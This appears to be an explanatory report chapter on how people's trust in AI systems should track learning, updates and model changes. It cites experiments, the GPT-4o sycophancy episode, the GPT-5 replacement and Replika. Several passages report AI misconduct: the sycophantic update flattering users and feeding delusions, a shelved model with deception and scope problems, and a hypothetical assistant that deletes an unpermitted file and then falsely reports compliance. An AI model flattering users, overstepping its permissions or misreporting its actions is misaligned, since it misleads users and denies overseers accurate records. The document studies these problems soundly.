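People gave the improving software 24 points more weight than the steady software, although the improving software's average error over the eight rounds was higher, at 6.3 per cent. The difference in weight was statistically significant, but people varied so much that it was only about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the standard errors that Berger and colleagues report. The evidence that people treated steady software worse than an equally accurate human was weaker and only marginally significant.

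People relied more on the improving software, and they were probably right to. When two forecasts are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best average weights each in inverse proportion to its squared error. People in a pretest were wrong by 5.5 per cent on average, so the best weight for the steady software's advice was about 50 per cent. If the improving software was again wrong by about 4.5 per cent in the ninth round, the best weight for its advice was about 60 per cent. On average, people gave the improving software roughly the right weight and the steady software too little. People who had seen no forecasts gave the software more weight than either record would justify.

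The advisor's learning in this experiment was scripted so that it improved after every round. Berger and colleagues point out that real machine learning can make a system temporarily worse, and that it is unclear how bad a start people will tolerate. In Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment with an improving aid, trust fell when the aid started at 50 per cent reliability.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested the same idea in seven preregistered studies in *How to overcome algorithm aversion*. According to a summary by The Living Library, clearly showing people that an algorithm had learned from past mistakes raised their trust in it and made them more inclined to prefer its predictions to a person's.

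The word "learning" alone may make people rely more on an algorithm. Across five studies with 1,167 participants, Chacon, Kausel and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing algorithm aversion*, found that people used algorithms labelled "learning" more than algorithms without the label in finance or health care tasks. Unlike a demonstration, a label doesn't let people judge the improvement for themselves, and makers could attach it to software that has stopped improving.

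However, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand after an algorithm failed if the algorithm used machine learning. This may be consistent with the forecasting experiments, because a customer could blame a company for the harm its algorithm has done and still expect the algorithm's next prediction to be better.

### Comparing ways of repairing trust

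The list of repair methods that de Visser and colleagues compiled in 2019 does not rank them by how well they work. But the methods can be compared by what they tell a user about the next case:

| Response to an error | What the user learns | When it justifies more trust in the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | The makers accept that there was an error | Rarely, unless the user thought the makers would ignore it |
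| Denial | The makers say the system was not at fault | If this is true, for example because the input was wrong |
| Explanation | Why the error happened | If it shows that the user's other cases are unaffected |
| Promise | The makers intend to prevent the error | If they have usually kept such promises |
| Correction | The system has changed | If tests show fewer errors in the cases the user depends on |

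An accurate explanation may also lower trust, and should do so if it shows that a fault affects more cases than the user had realised. The explanation would then have failed to repair trust, but the user's trust would better match the system's reliability.

Correcting a mistake in one piece of work is different from correcting its cause, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues concerned only the first. Each of 157 online participants played a student choosing courses with a human advisor. In half the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the advisor at first failed to notice. The advisor then found the error by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant, which found it, or received an automatic warning from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

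Students still trusted the advisor less after an initial failure. Without AI, they rated the advisor's trustworthiness at 64 out of 100 after an error and 85 when there had been none. When the advisor had called on the AI, the ratings were 67 and 83. Students were also less willing to use the advisor again after an error. On a seven-point scale, their willingness fell by 2.0 points without AI, 1.2 when the advisor called on the AI, and 0.6 when the AI stepped in automatically. This order suggests that the AI may have reduced the loss, but the differences between the three kinds of support were not statistically significant. With so few people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

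It makes sense that trust in the advisor did not fully recover, because correcting the student's schedule did not make the advisor any better at noticing invalid courses. Trust in the AI assistant did not increase significantly after it caught the error. Kim and colleagues infer that people still held the human advisor responsible, though the study did not measure responsibility directly. One success is also little evidence about the assistant. If a person's trust starts at 0.80, based on 8 successes and 2 failures, one more success raises it only to 0.82.

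Repeated corrections may do more to restore trust. Kim and colleagues cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that conspicuous errors can sharply reduce trust and that later corrective interactions can partly restore it.

### Trust over a long working relationship

People who have worked with a system for years judge each error against that history. In their 2019 model, de Visser and colleagues call this history *relationship equity*, the running balance of good and bad experiences between two teammates. Both results and social acts, such as apologies, count towards it. The idea draws on research into couples, which found that more positive than negative behaviour predicts better outcomes. In the model, a relationship with a high balance can withstand an error, but even a small error can seriously damage one whose balance is negative.

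The model is a set of propositions that still need testing. If people simply kept a tally of a tool's results, an error would also reduce their trust in an old tool less than in a new one, so this pattern alone would not show that people build up goodwill towards machines. A better test would compare two groups who had seen the same results from a machine, with only one group also receiving apologies and friendly messages from it.

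If relationship equity does work this way, a balance built up mostly with earlier versions of a system could lead people to excuse a new version's errors. De Visser and colleagues also predict that teammates with a high balance will make fewer formal agreements, such as rules about who checks whose work. People who relaxed those rules because of the old version's record might then overtrust the new one.

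The model also covers what a machine can do before it makes a mistake. If the machine warns that it may fail and then does, people have already lowered their expectations. If it fails without warning, it has to repair trust afterwards. But if it warns and then succeeds, it may have lowered trust for no reason, and repeated false warnings could produce lasting undertrust. An update can also make warnings less accurate, because a rule that predicted the old version's failures well may not predict the new version's.

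### When a learning system will not repeat an error

Users who are told that a system learns from its mistakes may conclude that it won't repeat a particular error. That conclusion is justified only under several conditions, one of which is that the system is still learning. A product built with machine learning may not change at all while people use it.

Information about the error must also reach the system or the people who retrain it. Some systems learn from explicit corrections, while others learn from what users do, as search engines do from clicks. If a clerk uses another program to fix a wrong claim without reporting the error, the software may learn nothing from the fix. If the software treats every accepted claim as correct, an error the clerk misses could make the software more likely to repeat the mistake.

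More data must be able to prevent this kind of error. No forecaster can predict the exact number of calls every day, and the improving advisor in Berger and colleagues' experiment was still wrong by 4.5 per cent in the eighth round. The system also has to apply what it has learned to similar cases, not just to the example it got wrong. Later training must not undo the improvement, as it did for many right answers in the language model updates described earlier. Finally, the user has to be working with the improved version.

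A user can rarely confirm all of this, but they can test whether a promised fix works. Suppose the makers of the insurance software say they have corrected its errors on foreign claims. If the fix works, the error rate will fall from 20 to 2 per cent. About 70 per cent of the makers' earlier fixes have worked, so the clerk should expect an error rate of 7.4 per cent. At that rate, leaving a foreign claim unchecked would cost £2.22 on average, less than the £3 for a check. But if the fix has failed, the clerk will go back to losing £600 a month by not checking.

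Checking the first ten foreign claims costs £30. If the fix has failed, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will be wrong. If all ten are right, the chance that the fix has worked rises from 70 to 95 per cent, and the clerk has good reason to stop checking. If the first one is wrong, the chance falls from 70 to 19 per cent, and the clerk should keep checking regardless of the announcement.

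## When an AI assistant's character changes

The clerk who checks ten foreign claims to test a promised fix knows what to look for, because the software does one job and its makers have said what was wrong. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT drafts letters, explains blood tests, writes code and listens to people's troubles, and one update can affect all of this. It can make the answers more or less accurate, change their tone, make the assistant more likely to refuse requests, or make it follow instructions less closely. A user who notices one of these changes still knows little about the others.

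In August 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and opinions of the new model depended on what people looked at. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that, in the chat interface, GPT-5 flattered users and reinforced their delusions less than GPT-4o did. The AI company Hugging Face tested GPT-5 on more than 350 prompts. When users shared vulnerabilities, it suggested talking to another person half as often as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem*. The journalist Mathew Ingram noted in *People fall in love with all kinds of things including AI chatbots* that some users found GPT-5 smart but cold.

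All three descriptions can be true, and no single score could cover them all. A compatibility score, for example, compares the two versions' right answers but leaves out tone and refusals.

### Ability, restraint and attachment

Trusting an assistant's *ability* means expecting it to do a task well. Trusting its *restraint* means expecting it to stay within its bounds, for example by not deleting files in other folders when told to tidy one. Both fit Lee and See's definition of trust, because either kind of failure can keep the person from achieving their goal. *Emotional attachment* is a bond with the assistant. An attached person turns to it for comfort and would grieve to lose it, but may still know that it gets facts wrong.

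Trust in an assistant's ability and trust in its restraint depend on different evidence. A wrong date in a letter is a reason to trust the assistant's ability less, while sending a letter without permission is a reason to trust its restraint less, however well written the letter is. A colder tone alone is not a reason to lower either kind of trust, although it may hurt someone who is attached to the assistant.

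One person often has all three towards the same product. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) draws on a survey of 204 people and 30 interviews with heavy users of ChatGPT and of Replika, a virtual companion app. It found that people moved freely between using a chatbot as a tool and as company. After an update, such a user may miss the way the assistant used to talk while also having to judge whether it still writes good code.

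### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update accidentally changed an assistant's character. The update to GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been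 holding sycophancy in check. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on prepared questions, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update.

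Users' approval was a poor test for this fault because people tend to like being agreed with. An invented example shows how trust can rise while reliability falls. Suppose a user gives an opinion on 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers, and is right 70 per cent of the time. The assistant is right 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the user's. An update then makes the assistant give in to the user in half the cases where it would have disagreed.

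| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the assistant agrees with the user | 660 | 830 |
| Questions on which both are wrong | 30 | 165 |
| Chance that a shared answer is right | 95% | 80% |
| Assistant's accuracy on these questions | 90% | 80% |
| Assistant's accuracy when the user gives no opinion | 90% | 90% |

When an assistant becomes more likely to give in to a user's opinions, the user hears "you're right" more often and has less reason to believe it. A test of neutral questions would show no change, because those questions contain no opinion for the assistant to give in to. Users who never ask leading questions would also correctly report that the assistant is as good as ever.

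The fault was a lack of restraint as well as accuracy. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave, including that they should not be sycophantic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company release a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI spent two days watching early use. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have talked to the old model, the new one, the new one with different instructions, and the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o. If a user correctly concluded over the weekend that the assistant had become a flatterer,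 that conclusion was out of date by Wednesday.

OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it later admitted that it had said too little in its release notes. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a poor personality as reasons to block a release.

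A list of known limitations would not have warned anyone in April, because OpenAI did not know that the model had become sycophantic. But an announcement of the update would have given users a reason to look for changes and a date for comparing earlier and later answers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so such announcements would have come fairly often.

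### GPT-5 and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. This time the company had advertised the change. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers. According to a press report summarised by the link blog skybrian, OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire the model for good on 13 February.

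Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read every post and sorted the posts by theme. In about 13 per cent, users said they depended on GPT-4o for work or other practical purposes. One person who ran a creative business described losing the model without notice as a huge blow. About 27 per cent expressed attachment, often in the language of bereavement. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

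Nearly half of the posts about dependence (93 of 192) also expressed attachment, which makes the practical complaints harder to assess. A user who misses the old tone may judge an equally good answer more harshly, and a user who has lost a carefully tuned way of working may describe that loss as a change of personality. Having people rate answers to their own requests without knowing which model wrote them could help separate the practical complaints from the emotional ones, if the answers had a similar tone.

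*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the campaign as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That fits many of the posts, but 99 posts in Lai's collection expressed practical dependence and no attachment. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of Japanese and English comments on the change, also separates attachment from complaints about performance. One English commenter found that GPT-5 sometimes did better than the old model but fell behind competitors in other tasks. That user was describing a new error boundary, much as someone recalibrating their trust should.

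Some of the anger was directed at OpenAI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a much larger set of posts from the campaign, about 57,000 of which could be sorted by theme. Around 8,500 described experiences with GPT-4o, and nearly 8,800 concerned OpenAI's response and whether people could trust the company. A user can sensibly keep trusting a model while losing some trust in the company that decides how long it stays available.

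Lai also found that posts mentioning the loss of model choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (27.7 per cent against 14.9). Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, the figure was 51.6 per cent, but there were only 31 of them. This is an association, and part of it may arise because people who write about coercion also tend to write about rights.

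Losing the choice also made it harder for users to compare the models. While both models are available, a user can give them the same task and compare the results. After a forced replacement, the user can only compare new answers with saved ones or with memories, and users may remember a favourite assistant as better than it was.

### Replika and the evidence from Reddit

In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its virtual companions. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adults outside Italy. Some of them were so attached to their companions that they took the sudden refusals as romantic rejection. The removal was temporary, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots.

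Julian De Freitas and colleagues compared reactions to this change and to the arrival of GPT-5 in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They collected 54,861 posts written on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after each update. According to Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, the share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 per cent for Replika and from 20 to 33 per cent for ChatGPT. In both forums, people wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else.

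A language model classified the posts, and two of the researchers checked 350 by hand. Negativity among Replika users stayed high on 29 of the 30 days after the update, according to Infobae's *Por qué las actualizaciones de chatbots emocionales pueden tener impacto* (2026). Volný's *Z pohledu firmy se změnil produkt. Z pohledu uživatele možná někdo známý* reports that Replika users wrote with more sadness, while ChatGPT users reacted mainly with anger, irritation and surprise. This may be because Replika users were more likely than ChatGPT users to have lost company rather than a tool they liked.

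The researchers also ran seven surveys with 1,452 people in total. In the main one, active Replika users imagined losing their companion and other things, including a favourite app, a car and a voice assistant. They expected to grieve more for the companion than for any of the inanimate objects. In another survey, shortly after the 2023 update, people who felt that their chatbot's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse well-being. This perceived change may have caused the distress, but people who were already distressed may also have been quicker to feel that their companion had changed.

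About 20 per cent of the Replika posts and 15 per cent of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss also mentioned mental health, using words such as "depressed" or "suicide". These figures are based only on word counts, and nobody assessed the people who wrote the posts. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of research on changed or lost AI companions, notes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on them as a clinical disorder.

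People who post also differ from people who don't. De Freitas points out that Reddit users choose to take part and are more likely to be heavy users. He expects the average person to react in the same direction but less strongly, though the posts can't test this. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each, and anyone content with GPT-5 had little reason to use a hashtag asking for its predecessor. The percentages therefore describe what campaigners wrote about and can't be used to estimate what share of ChatGPT's users held the same views.

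The share of negative posts can rise even if regular posters don't change their minds. Suppose a Replika forum normally has 1,000 posts a month, of which 130 are negative. If the regulars carry on as before and upset users who had never posted add 400 negative posts, the negative share reaches 38 per cent. In a ChatGPT forum of the same size, fewer than 200 such posts would raise the share from 20 to 33 per cent. The upset would still be real, but fewer people would feel it than the averages suggest.

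Figures on ChatGPT use give some idea of how unusual these users might be. Chatterji and colleagues analysed over 1.1 million conversations and found that only 1.9 per cent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, according to *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In Zhao and colleagues' own sample of 625 active users, 84.4 per cent said they used AI mostly for productivity. But the Harvard Gazette mentions polling in which 27 per cent of Americans used chatbots for personal matters. These figures are compatible, because many people may have such conversations occasionally while mostly asking for help with things like recipes and spreadsheets. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, so even a small share of messages could have come from many people.

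De Freitas recommends that companies take attachment seriously and change a model's warmth as little as possible. The events of April 2025 show why this is difficult. GPT-5 was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced, and people who miss a supportive companion may partly miss one that agreed with them too readily. Keeping the warmth and removing the empty agreement would be better for them, if developers can separate the two. If they can't, users' distress is a good reason to make the change gently, but it isn't evidence that the older model deserved more trust.

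### Complaints that a model has got worse

OpenAI announced GPT-5, so users knew that the model had changed. People also often complain that a model has become worse when no change has been announced. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users respond to new models, paraphrases a GPT-5.1 user's complaint that tasks which normally took a minute were coming back in ten seconds as nonsense. We can't tell from the complaint alone whether the model had a fault or the user had a run of bad luck, and OpenAI is not known to have confirmed a fault.

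Some complaints of this kind have turned out to be right. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, confirmed that three bugs in its infrastructure had worsened some of Claude's answers between August and early September. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, as some users had suspected it did.

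Users were right that something was wrong, but they could not tell what. The bugs had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so one person could get bad responses all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. Even Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

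Counting complaints would not have settled the matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a million people each judge 20 answers in a week, and normally one answer in ten is bad. A fault then sends 0.8 per cent of these people to a faulty server for the whole week, where four answers in ten are bad. About 7,000 of them will get six or more bad answers, at least three times the usual number. But so will about 11,000 people whose server is working normally, by chance. Only 39 per cent of the people with good reason to feel that the assistant has got worse will have met the fault, and nobody in either group can tell which group they are in.

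Even without a fault, more than 11,000 people would have had such a week, and some of them would post about it. Other people would then look more closely at the bad answers they had received. Users can also change what they ask. Someone who starts with easy tasks, where an assistant succeeds 95 per cent of the time, may come to trust it with harder ones, where it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Once half of the tasks are hard, the overall success rate is 82.5 per cent, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

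Outsiders can detect a change more reliably by asking the same questions again under the same conditions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested one model twice through the same *API endpoint*, the address that programs use to reach a model, and found that its behaviour reversed completely within two months. That is much stronger evidence of a change than a memory of better answers, but it doesn't show whether the developer changed the model, its instructions or something else. Fortune reports that after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found the lines responsible. Only OpenAI could confirm that, and it attributed the problem mainly to training.

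A user who suspects that an assistant has declined should neither dismiss the suspicion nor treat it as settled. If the assistant's work is easy to check, checking it more closely for a few days protects the user in case the suspicion is right. Lowering trust permanently would be a mistake if the cause was a server fault that the developer has since repaired.

### When restraint is the problem

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests found problems with deception and with keeping to the scope of what the model was authorised to do. Reuters covered the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), following a report in the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had intended to release the model, so it presumably considered it capable enough to be useful, but the tests raised concerns about its restraint.

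Poor restraint can do more harm in a more capable assistant, because people give it more to do. Suppose an office lets an assistant work through its email and files. The old version completes 80 per cent of tasks and goes beyond its permissions in one of every 1,000. The new version completes 90 per cent but oversteps in one of every 100. If a completed task is worth £10 and an overstep costs £2,000 on average, the office gains £6 per task with the old version and loses £11 per task with the new one.

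The office's experience would at first suggest the opposite. After 50 tasks, the new version will have completed about 45, compared with about 40 for the old one, and there is a 61 per cent chance that it won't have overstepped at all. The office would need about 300 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one overstep. People can learn about ability from ordinary use, because every task tests it. Restraint fails rarely, so users have to base their trust in it largely on tests that somebody else has run.

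Deception makes it harder for users to adjust their trust when an assistant's character changes. If an assistant deletes a file it had no permission to touch and then reports that it followed its instructions, a user who relies on the report will count the task as a success. Their trust will rise when it should have fallen, and it will rise further with each false report they believe. To catch the deception, the user or someone else has to read a record that the assistant can't alter, such as a log of the files it opened and the messages it sent.

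## What to tell people about learning, limits and risks

Few people will read a full log of what an assistant has done, so beyond their own experience, most of what they know about a new version comes from update notices and from on-screen warnings and confidence scores. People can learn from these messages that the system has changed, how its behaviour differs, where it fails, how likely it is to be right in the current case, or what harm a failure would do. Each kind of information corrects a different error in trust, so a message that covers only one can leave the other errors uncorrected.

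### That the system has changed

Telling people only that the automation has changed can prompt them to revise trust based on the old version, but they can't tell from that alone whether to trust the new version more or less.

Mohanty and colleagues note that design guidelines encourage makers to announce changes in what a model can do, yet makers often say little. To describe a change accurately, they would have to test both versions in every setting where people use them. This becomes impractical once a model is part of specialised work that its developers never planned for. Announcements can also put people off updating. Earlier research on ordinary software found that people avoid updates when they expect disruption or the loss of a favourite feature, and that many turn off automatic updates after a bad experience. They then keep a version whose faults the makers may already have fixed.

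Even people who know about a change may disagree about what it means. In April 2023, Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website whose search page Mohanty and colleagues copied for their experiment, added a newer face recognition model and let users switch between it and the old one. The researchers asked ten active users to keep a diary for two weeks and found that model changes led them to form different folk theories about how the models worked.

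People may also assume that a change is an improvement. Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, suspect that people learn this from advertising, which always presents newer products as better. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite a finding by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves that just telling people about an update can help restore their trust after a failure. Restored trust helps them only if the update fixed the fault, and a notice alone is no evidence that it did.

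A notice should also explain whether the system learns between updates, and from what. Wang and Yin cite research in which people who knew little about AI expected a model to correct its errors on its own. If the system does not learn from corrections, saying so removes this reason for overtrust. If it does learn in use, its makers have no single date of change to announce, but they can regularly report how its accuracy has changed.

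### How its behaviour differs

People need to know what the new version does differently to decide whether to trust it more or less. Many systems display reasons for their answers, and an update can change these reasons even where the answers stay the same. Wang and Yin tested how people respond to such changes.

In one experiment, 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous. They saw an AI model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it, such as a smooth cap and closely spaced gills. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update, and people judged 15 more. Every group received the same predictions, but after the update the features shown with them differed. One group saw features that followed the old pattern, another usually saw one feature from that pattern, and the last usually saw none. Two more experiments, with 806 people in total, used the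 same design for loan applications, where most people have some idea of what should matter, such as income and credit score rather than the month of the loan.

People noticed that the reasons had changed, especially if they had understood the old pattern. But the change had no reliable effect on how often their decisions matched the model's. The trust they reported did not reliably change with mushrooms either, but with loans it rose when the reasons became more sensible and fell when they became less so. The model's predictions were the same in every group, so people were right not to let the new reasons change how much they relied on it. The experiments do not show whether they would have adjusted their reliance if the predictions had become worse too.

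Among people who had understood the old pattern, those who saw a larger change in the reasons also tended to think the model had become more accurate. They had no evidence for this, because nobody learned which predictions were right. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that makers who emphasise how much a model has changed may raise trust without showing that it has improved.

Wang and Yin recommend highlighting the parts of an explanation that have changed and giving the reason for the change, though they did not test this advice. A user who sees that a model now relies on an unfamiliar feature could use that reason to judge whether the makers have found a useful pattern or introduced a fault.

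Solomon and colleagues, at the Technion in Israel, tested whether people can judge an update better by watching both versions at work. Participants helped train a program to play a simple grid game. It earned points for collecting blue and green balls and lost points for collecting red balls, entering lava and taking extra steps. Participants first practised the game themselves, then went through five rounds of updates. In each round, they watched the program play and corrected moves they disagreed with. The software then chose from a set of ready-trained programs the one that best matched all their corrections so far.

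The researchers recruited 308 people and analysed the results of 280, whom they had divided at random into four groups:

| Presentation of the update | People | What they saw |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A text announcing the update |
| Familiar case | 62 | Both versions on the board they had just corrected |
| Random case | 76 | Both versions on a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
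| Largest difference | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

People who saw a demonstration had first read a warning that updates could make the program better or worse, and they chose afterwards which version to keep. The notice-only group had to accept every update. Of those updates, 65 per cent improved the program's average score across the 18 boards, so anyone who assumed that every update helped would have been wrong about a third of the time.

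When an update was harmful, people who saw the largest difference kept the old version 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw a replay of the familiar case did so only 42.0 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The replay accurately showed what had happened on one board, but people needed to know how the program would do on all of them. The software had chosen the new version because it fitted corrections, including those people had just made on that board, so it could do better there and worse elsewhere.

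The replay was more useful for judging the familiar board alone. When an update was an improvement, people who saw the replay chose the better version for that board 89.8 per cent of the time, against 77.7 per cent for those who saw the largest difference. People also rated the replay better at showing how their feedback had changed the program's behaviour (5.06 against 4.55). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of demonstration. A maker who relied on these ratings might well choose the replay, although it left people worse at rejecting harmful updates.

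People who had seen the largest differences also ended up with better programs, which scored 9.77 on average, compared with 9.02 in the random-case group and 8.11 in the notice-only group, which could not refuse bad updates. Each person then chose whether to play a final game for a bonus themselves or let the program play it. Those who let the program play had better programs than those who played themselves, but only in the largest-difference group. This is the experiment's best evidence about calibration, because it compares people's reliance with how good their program was.

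The evidence is strong for this game, but the statistical tests appear to treat each round as a separate observation when one person could contribute five. That would make the differences look more certain than they are. It is less clear how well the method would work for real updates. The researchers had to score both versions on every board to find the one with the largest difference. A maker who can do this can also publish the average scores, or decide not to release a worse version. Demonstrations add more when users disagree about what counts as better, as they do about an assistant's tone.

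A single extreme case can also mislead people. Suppose a new version gains half a point on each of 17 boards and loses five points on the last. It is slightly better on average, but people shown only the largest difference would see only the loss. Makers could avoid this by showing the largest gain, the largest loss, and how many cases improved and worsened. Solomon and colleagues suggest combining the largest difference with a familiar replay, but they have not yet tested the combination.

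### Where it fails

Telling people which cases a system handles badly can correct their overtrust in those cases, even if their overall trust is about right. It can also prevent undertrust after a failure, because people who expected the failure have less reason to lower their trust.

Researchers at Ulm University tested how warning people about a specific cause of malfunction affects their trust in an automated car. In their simulator, 47 people rode along a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. Beforehand, about half of them learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop at the roadside. They also experienced such a stop before the main drive. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Halfway through the drive, the car malfunctioned for some people in each group.

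Among the 11 people who experienced the malfunction without the fuller warning, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then recovered to 5.55. Among the 12 who had received the warning, it fell only from 5.75 to 5.67, then rose to 5.83. The two groups differed little by the end of the drive. The warning did not significantly lower trust before the drive, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

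The fall in trust was statistically significant only without the warning. This does not show that the two falls differed, and with groups of 11 and 12 people the difference may be due to chance. The practice stop may also have helped more than the explanation did. The experiment is modest evidence that a warning reduces overreaction to a failure. It provides no direct evidence that a warning prevents overtrust, because the researchers did not measure whether informed drivers watched the road more carefully near white lorries.

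A warning is most useful if people can recognise the difficult case before the system fails. Drivers can watch for a white lorry, but not for "inputs unlike the training data". After an update, makers should warn people first about weaknesses that the old version did not have. The doctor who had stopped checking predictions about elderly patients needed to know about new errors in those predictions more than about errors she already checked for.

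### How sure it is in this case

A confidence score can help when people's trust is about right on average but varies too little with the system's reliability, so that they overtrust it in difficult cases and undertrust it in easy ones.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other half saw continual updates of the aid's confidence, including how it had changed over time. This second group had significantly fewer ice-related stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. Seeing the aid's confidence fall may have prompted them to reconsider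 an earlier decision.

Better calibration of trust does not always lead to better decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a finding by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) that showing an AI system's confidence in each task improved calibration but not performance. This can happen when the same cases are hard for both people and the system. People then learn to doubt the system's answer but have no better answer of their own.

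Confidence scores may also be wrong. Image classifiers usually calculate a probability for each category, and designers often display the highest one as the system's confidence. But *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) explains that these probabilities can be poorly calibrated, so that a classifier's wrong answers often have high scores. It also cites evidence that unreliable cues can make people's trust less accurate.

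Suppose a medical aid is right in 99 per cent of the cases where it displays 99 per cent confidence. A check costs £20 in staff time, and an uncaught error costs £1,000 on average. Errors then cost an average of £10 per unchecked case, so staff save money by not checking. After an update that changes nothing on the screen, the aid is right in only 93 per cent of the cases where it displays the same score. Errors now cost an average of £70 per unchecked case.

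Makers can reduce this problem by training a separate network to estimate whether the classifier's answer is right. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, this network gave mostly high scores to correct answers and mostly low scores to errors, while scores based on category probabilities overlapped much more between the two. People can also learn to correct for misleading scores, as they did in Li and Steyvers' experiment, but they had immediate feedback, whereas a doctor may wait weeks for it. Makers should therefore compare the scores with actual results after every update, separately for each kind of case that users treat differently.

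The form of a message affects how much harm it does when it is wrong. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display describing the problem, and nine had one telling them what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given wrong information did worse than those with no aid, especially when the display told them what to do. The groups were small, but there is a plausible reason for this result. Pilots can compare a description of the problem with how the aircraft is behaving, while an instruction gives them less to check.

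### What a failure would cost

Telling people what errors cost can help them decide how much to rely on a system, though it doesn't make their trust more accurate. Suppose a check costs £20 and catches every error. Someone who correctly expects the system to be right 90 per cent of the time should check cases where an error would cost £1,000, but not those where it would cost £100.

Users often know more than the makers about what an error would cost, and a doctor doesn't need a software company to explain why a missed fracture matters. But they may not know which errors an update has made more common. Suppose a false alarm costs £50 and a missed fracture costs £1,000:

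| Errors in 1,000 X-rays | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 60 | 20 |
| Missed fractures | 10 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 96% |
| Total cost of errors | £13,000 | £21,000 |

The new version is more accurate, but its errors do more harm. A notice that gave only its accuracy would encourage doctors to check less when they should check more. Makers can avoid this by reporting false alarms and missed fractures separately, even if they leave the hospital to judge how harmful each is.

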